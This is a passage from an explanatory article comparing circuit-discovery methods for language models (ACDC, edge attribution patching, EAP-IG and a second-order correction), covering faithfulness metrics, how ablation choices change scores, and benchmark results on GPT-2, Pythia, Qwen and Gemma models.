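The choice of metric probably made this worse. On the classification tasks, which were 14 of the 16, EAP used cross-entropy loss, not logit difference. The gradient of this loss with respect to the right answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. At a probability of 0.999 the gradient is only −0.001, whereas for logit difference it is always 1. Shrinking all the scores equally wouldn't change their order. But when the loss is almost flat at the clean input, its slope there poorly predicts the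 effect of a large change, and the average over prompts depends mostly on the few where the model is least sure. EAP-IG also takes gradients closer to the corrupted input, where the loss is no longer flat, which would explain why it did so much better. EAP might also have done better with logit difference.

InterpBench has other limits. Its models are tiny and each does only one task, while a real language model fits many circuits into the same components. The known circuits are also open to doubt. For the 16 models in the comparison, the training disturbed nodes outside the circuit only one at a time, so these nodes could still compensate for one another. Gupta and colleagues disturbed about half of the outside nodes together in later models. When they replaced activations with zeros, which the training had never done, some outside nodes had large effects.

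### ACDC's lasting contribution

David Atkinson thinks ACDC matters more as a way of framing the problem than as an algorithm. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a course page he wrote with Nikhil Prakash in 2024, he argues that ACDC's core idea was that researchers can automate circuit discovery and judge the algorithms against known circuits. He thinks this idea has "held up reasonably well".

His low opinion of ACDC rests partly on old numbers. The page gives overall AUCs of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for SP. These figures predate the bug fix, although the page came out a year after the correction. In the corrected results, ACDC with KL divergence beats SP on all three language tasks. But with the task metric, ACDC averages 0.58 over those tasks and the two Tracr models, compared with 0.64 for SP and 0.72 for HISP, so his judgement still holds under that metric.

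His point about framing is more persuasive. "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" used ACDC's tasks, graphs and reference circuits to argue that EAP was the better method. InterpBench also tests methods against reference circuits, but it uses circuits that researchers trained into the models instead of circuits that people had pieced together.

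## Whether the circuits are faithful to the model

Researchers can also judge a circuit without comparing it to a known correct one, by testing whether it can do the task on its own. They run the model on the clean prompt, leave the circuit's edges alone, and give every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, the task metric should stay close to the intact model's, a property researchers call faithfulness.

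In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues normalise the result so that they can compare tasks with different metrics:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Faithfulness is the share of the gap between the whole model's clean and corrupted results that remains when only the circuit's edges are intact. On the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, GPT-2 Small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, a gap of 3.77. A circuit that averaged 3.23 would be 3.20 above the corrupted result, so its faithfulness would be 3.20 ÷ 3.77, or about 85%.

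The same faithfulness percentage can mean different things on different tasks. In the Capital-Country task, the clean prompt might be "Tirana, the capital of" and the corrupted one might name Brasilia. The logit for the right country minus the logit for the wrong one averages 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. A circuit that scored the two countries equally would therefore have a faithfulness of 52%. On IOI, a circuit with that faithfulness would score the right name about two logits higher than the wrong one.

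### EAP's circuits

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Besides IOI, Greater-Than and Capital-Country, they used gender bias (whether "The nurse said that" continues with "she" or "he"), subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb) and hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"). They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where smaller circuits failed. They aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

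EAP's circuits could closely match the published ones and still be unfaithful to the model. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the published IOI circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the circuit chosen by the same criterion had a faithfulness of 51%.

Overlap can be misleading because it counts every node or edge equally, while the model may depend heavily on a few. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. The task depends on this edge, and the other methods all gave it a high score.

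EAP also selected edges out of many attention heads without selecting any edges into them. These heads receive only corrupted inputs and add nothing to the circuit, so Hanna and colleagues removed them. At 100 and 200 edges, this removed the entire EAP circuit for subject-verb agreement.

Node overlap still partly predicts how faithful one task's circuit is on another task. When Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of that came from pairs of circuits that share almost no nodes or almost all of them. The Capital-Country and hypernymy circuits have a moderate node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit is 61% faithful on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit is only 20% faithful on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference.

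### How EAP-IG works

EAP goes wrong when the metric is flat near the clean input but changes further away. A small function with two inputs shows the problem:

f(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and ablation sets them to 0. The output is 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0, so this is an OR gate, like the earlier toy case in which either of two heads is enough.

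- **Activation patching** sets x to 0 and leaves y at 1. The output is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so nothing changes. The same happens with y, and both inputs score 0.
- **EAP** takes the gradient at the clean point, where the value inside the ReLU is −1. ReLU is flat there, so both inputs again score 0.
- **ACDC** deletes whichever input it tests first and keeps the other, as in the toy case.
- **Integrated gradients** moves both inputs together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each input is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so it averages 0.5. Each input gets a score of 0.5, ignoring the sign, and together they account for the full change of 1.

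EAP-IG applies this idea to edges. It blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

score(u→v) = (z_u,corrupted − z_u,clean) · average over k = 1…m of ∂L/∂(input of v) at blend k

Blend k of m is k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With five steps, the OR gate's gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each input scores their average, 0.4, instead of the exact 0.5. With one step, the only gradient comes from the clean prompt, so the method is the same as EAP.

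The inputs must move together. If y stays at 1 while x moves from 0 to 1, the output stays at 1, and x won't score above zero however many steps are used.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP but still far faster than testing edges one by one. Three steps worked nearly as well. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs matched EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. On the OR gate, this average gives the exact answer, since the two gradients are 0 and 1.

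### Where EAP-IG helped

With the task metric, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. On a scale where 1 is full faithfulness, the gain on Greater-Than was about 0.1 for small circuits. The gain on Capital-Country was at least 0.2 at every circuit size, and the gains on subject-verb agreement and hypernymy were larger. With 2,000 edges and KL divergence, which EAP cannot use, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit for hypernymy, while EAP's circuit was only halfway to full faithfulness.

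Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from exact activation patching scores, which EAP and EAP-IG both try to approximate. On IOI with logit difference, the faithfulness of these circuits quickly passed 0.8, while that of the EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6. The gap did not appear with KL divergence. Exact patching also did better on gender bias, but only for circuits of up to 500 edges.

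EAP-IG improves on EAP without estimating every edge more accurately. Its scores correlated better with exact patching than EAP's did, above 0.8 on every task, but its average error was not consistently smaller. Its ranking was closer to the exact ranking only for roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit, and was further from it across all edges.

Hanna and colleagues did not run ACDC, so none of this shows that ACDC is more faithful than EAP. They pointed out that even exact patching scores each edge separately, so ACDC might find better circuits.

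### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested the published IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. To measure this, they replaced whole nodes outside the circuit with average activations and kept the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit used them.

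Other reasonable choices produced scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating edges at specific token positions, the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, gave a median well over 100%. Using values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. The circuit's average is 80% of the model's average. But the circuit recovers 50% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores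 on IOI. An average can also hide that a circuit recovers too little of the logit difference on some prompts and too much on others.

The correct circuit also depends on the choice of ablation. One of the Tracr models that Conmy and colleagues used calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Replacing that edge's value with the corrupted one therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes information the model needs, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

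Conmy and colleagues scored circuits against the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the edges needed under corrupted values instead, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, as did edge-level versions of HISP and Subnetwork Probing. ACDC's poor scores on these models with corrupted values therefore came from using the zero-ablation edges as the reference.

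This is a good reason not to compare faithfulness percentages from different studies. It is a weaker objection to comparing EAP with EAP-IG, because Hanna and colleagues tested every circuit the same way, with the same kind of corrupted values that the methods had used to score the edges. The ranking of the two methods could still change under another ablation.

### ACDC against EAP-IG

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* directly compares ACDC and EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, copying, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They corrupted all edges outside each circuit and measured how often the circuit ranked the target first.

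| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same number of edges | EAP-IG, larger circuit | Size of the larger circuit relative to ACDC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% | 36% | 1.5 times |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 49% | 2 times |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 58% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 58% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% | 5 times |

The gap is very large and favours ACDC, the slower method. Part of it may come from the researchers building EAP-IG's circuits out of the top-scoring edges, which can leave pieces that don't connect. Hanna and colleagues had avoided some of this by starting each circuit at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into it. The comparison also covers only one task. ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours to find its 75 circuits, or nearly ten GPU-hours each.

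Those 75 circuits came from prompts with common or rare words, with three fresh samples of prompts for each condition. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same condition. Yet across the five models, circuits were 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on one another's test prompts as on their own, so a faithful circuit may not be the only one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect real differences by training small transformers to answer both by copying from the prompt and by recalling a memorised table. In six of these models, they confirmed that the two behaviours used different components. The circuits for the two behaviours then overlapped much less, and the components specific to one behaviour did not help with the other.

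Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a looser test can make a poor circuit look faithful. Many studies preserve all the outgoing connections of any node in the circuit, including edges that the method excluded. When they tried this on the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A comparison between ACDC and EAP has to avoid this looser test, since both methods are meant to identify which edges matter.

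### Correcting the estimates

Another way to improve on EAP is to make its estimates of activation patching more accurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly for individual attention heads and neurons. They found that the errors came mainly from how the network downstream of the patched component responded. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

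Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

predicted change = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and the Hessian H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. For the function x², moving from 0 to 3 gives a gradient term of 0 and a second-order term of ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, which is the exact change in the function. A program can compute Hδ without building the whole matrix, so the correction takes only about three times as much computation as one backward pass. When the change is too large for one step, the method can divide it into several smaller steps.

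Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0% in one step and to 3.0% in five. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4% in one step and to 3.5% in five. A single step is not always reliable, because in Pythia-410M it raised the error on IOI from 22.3% to 47.5%, although five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

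The correction can change which components a researcher selects. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. One corrected step moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also flag scores that may be unreliable by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio requires computing the second-order term, so flagging saves compute mainly when the full correction would take several steps.

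Better estimates of individual effects still don't solve the problem of redundancy. In the OR gate, the second derivatives at the clean point are also zero, so the corrected scores remain 0. Those scores exactly match the effect of patching one input alone. EAP-IG instead measures the inputs' contributions when everything changes together, so it gives each input credit.

Whether the correction improves whole circuits is therefore a separate question, which Zhang and Wang tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues in 2025. EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. The benchmark summarises results over a range of circuit sizes with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how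 far circuits depart from the full model in either direction, so lower is better.

| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: five-step correction | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
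| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had the highest CPR and EAP had the lowest CMD. Zhang and Wang did not include ACDC in this comparison.

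EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP everywhere. Its CMD was better than EAP's in GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-0.5B but worse on all three Gemma-2-2B tasks. CMD is the better measure of faithfulness, because a CPR above 1 means that the circuits, averaged over their sizes, did better on the task than the full model. Leaving out IOI's negative name movers, for example, raises a circuit's CPR, but CMD counts the resulting departure from the model as an error.
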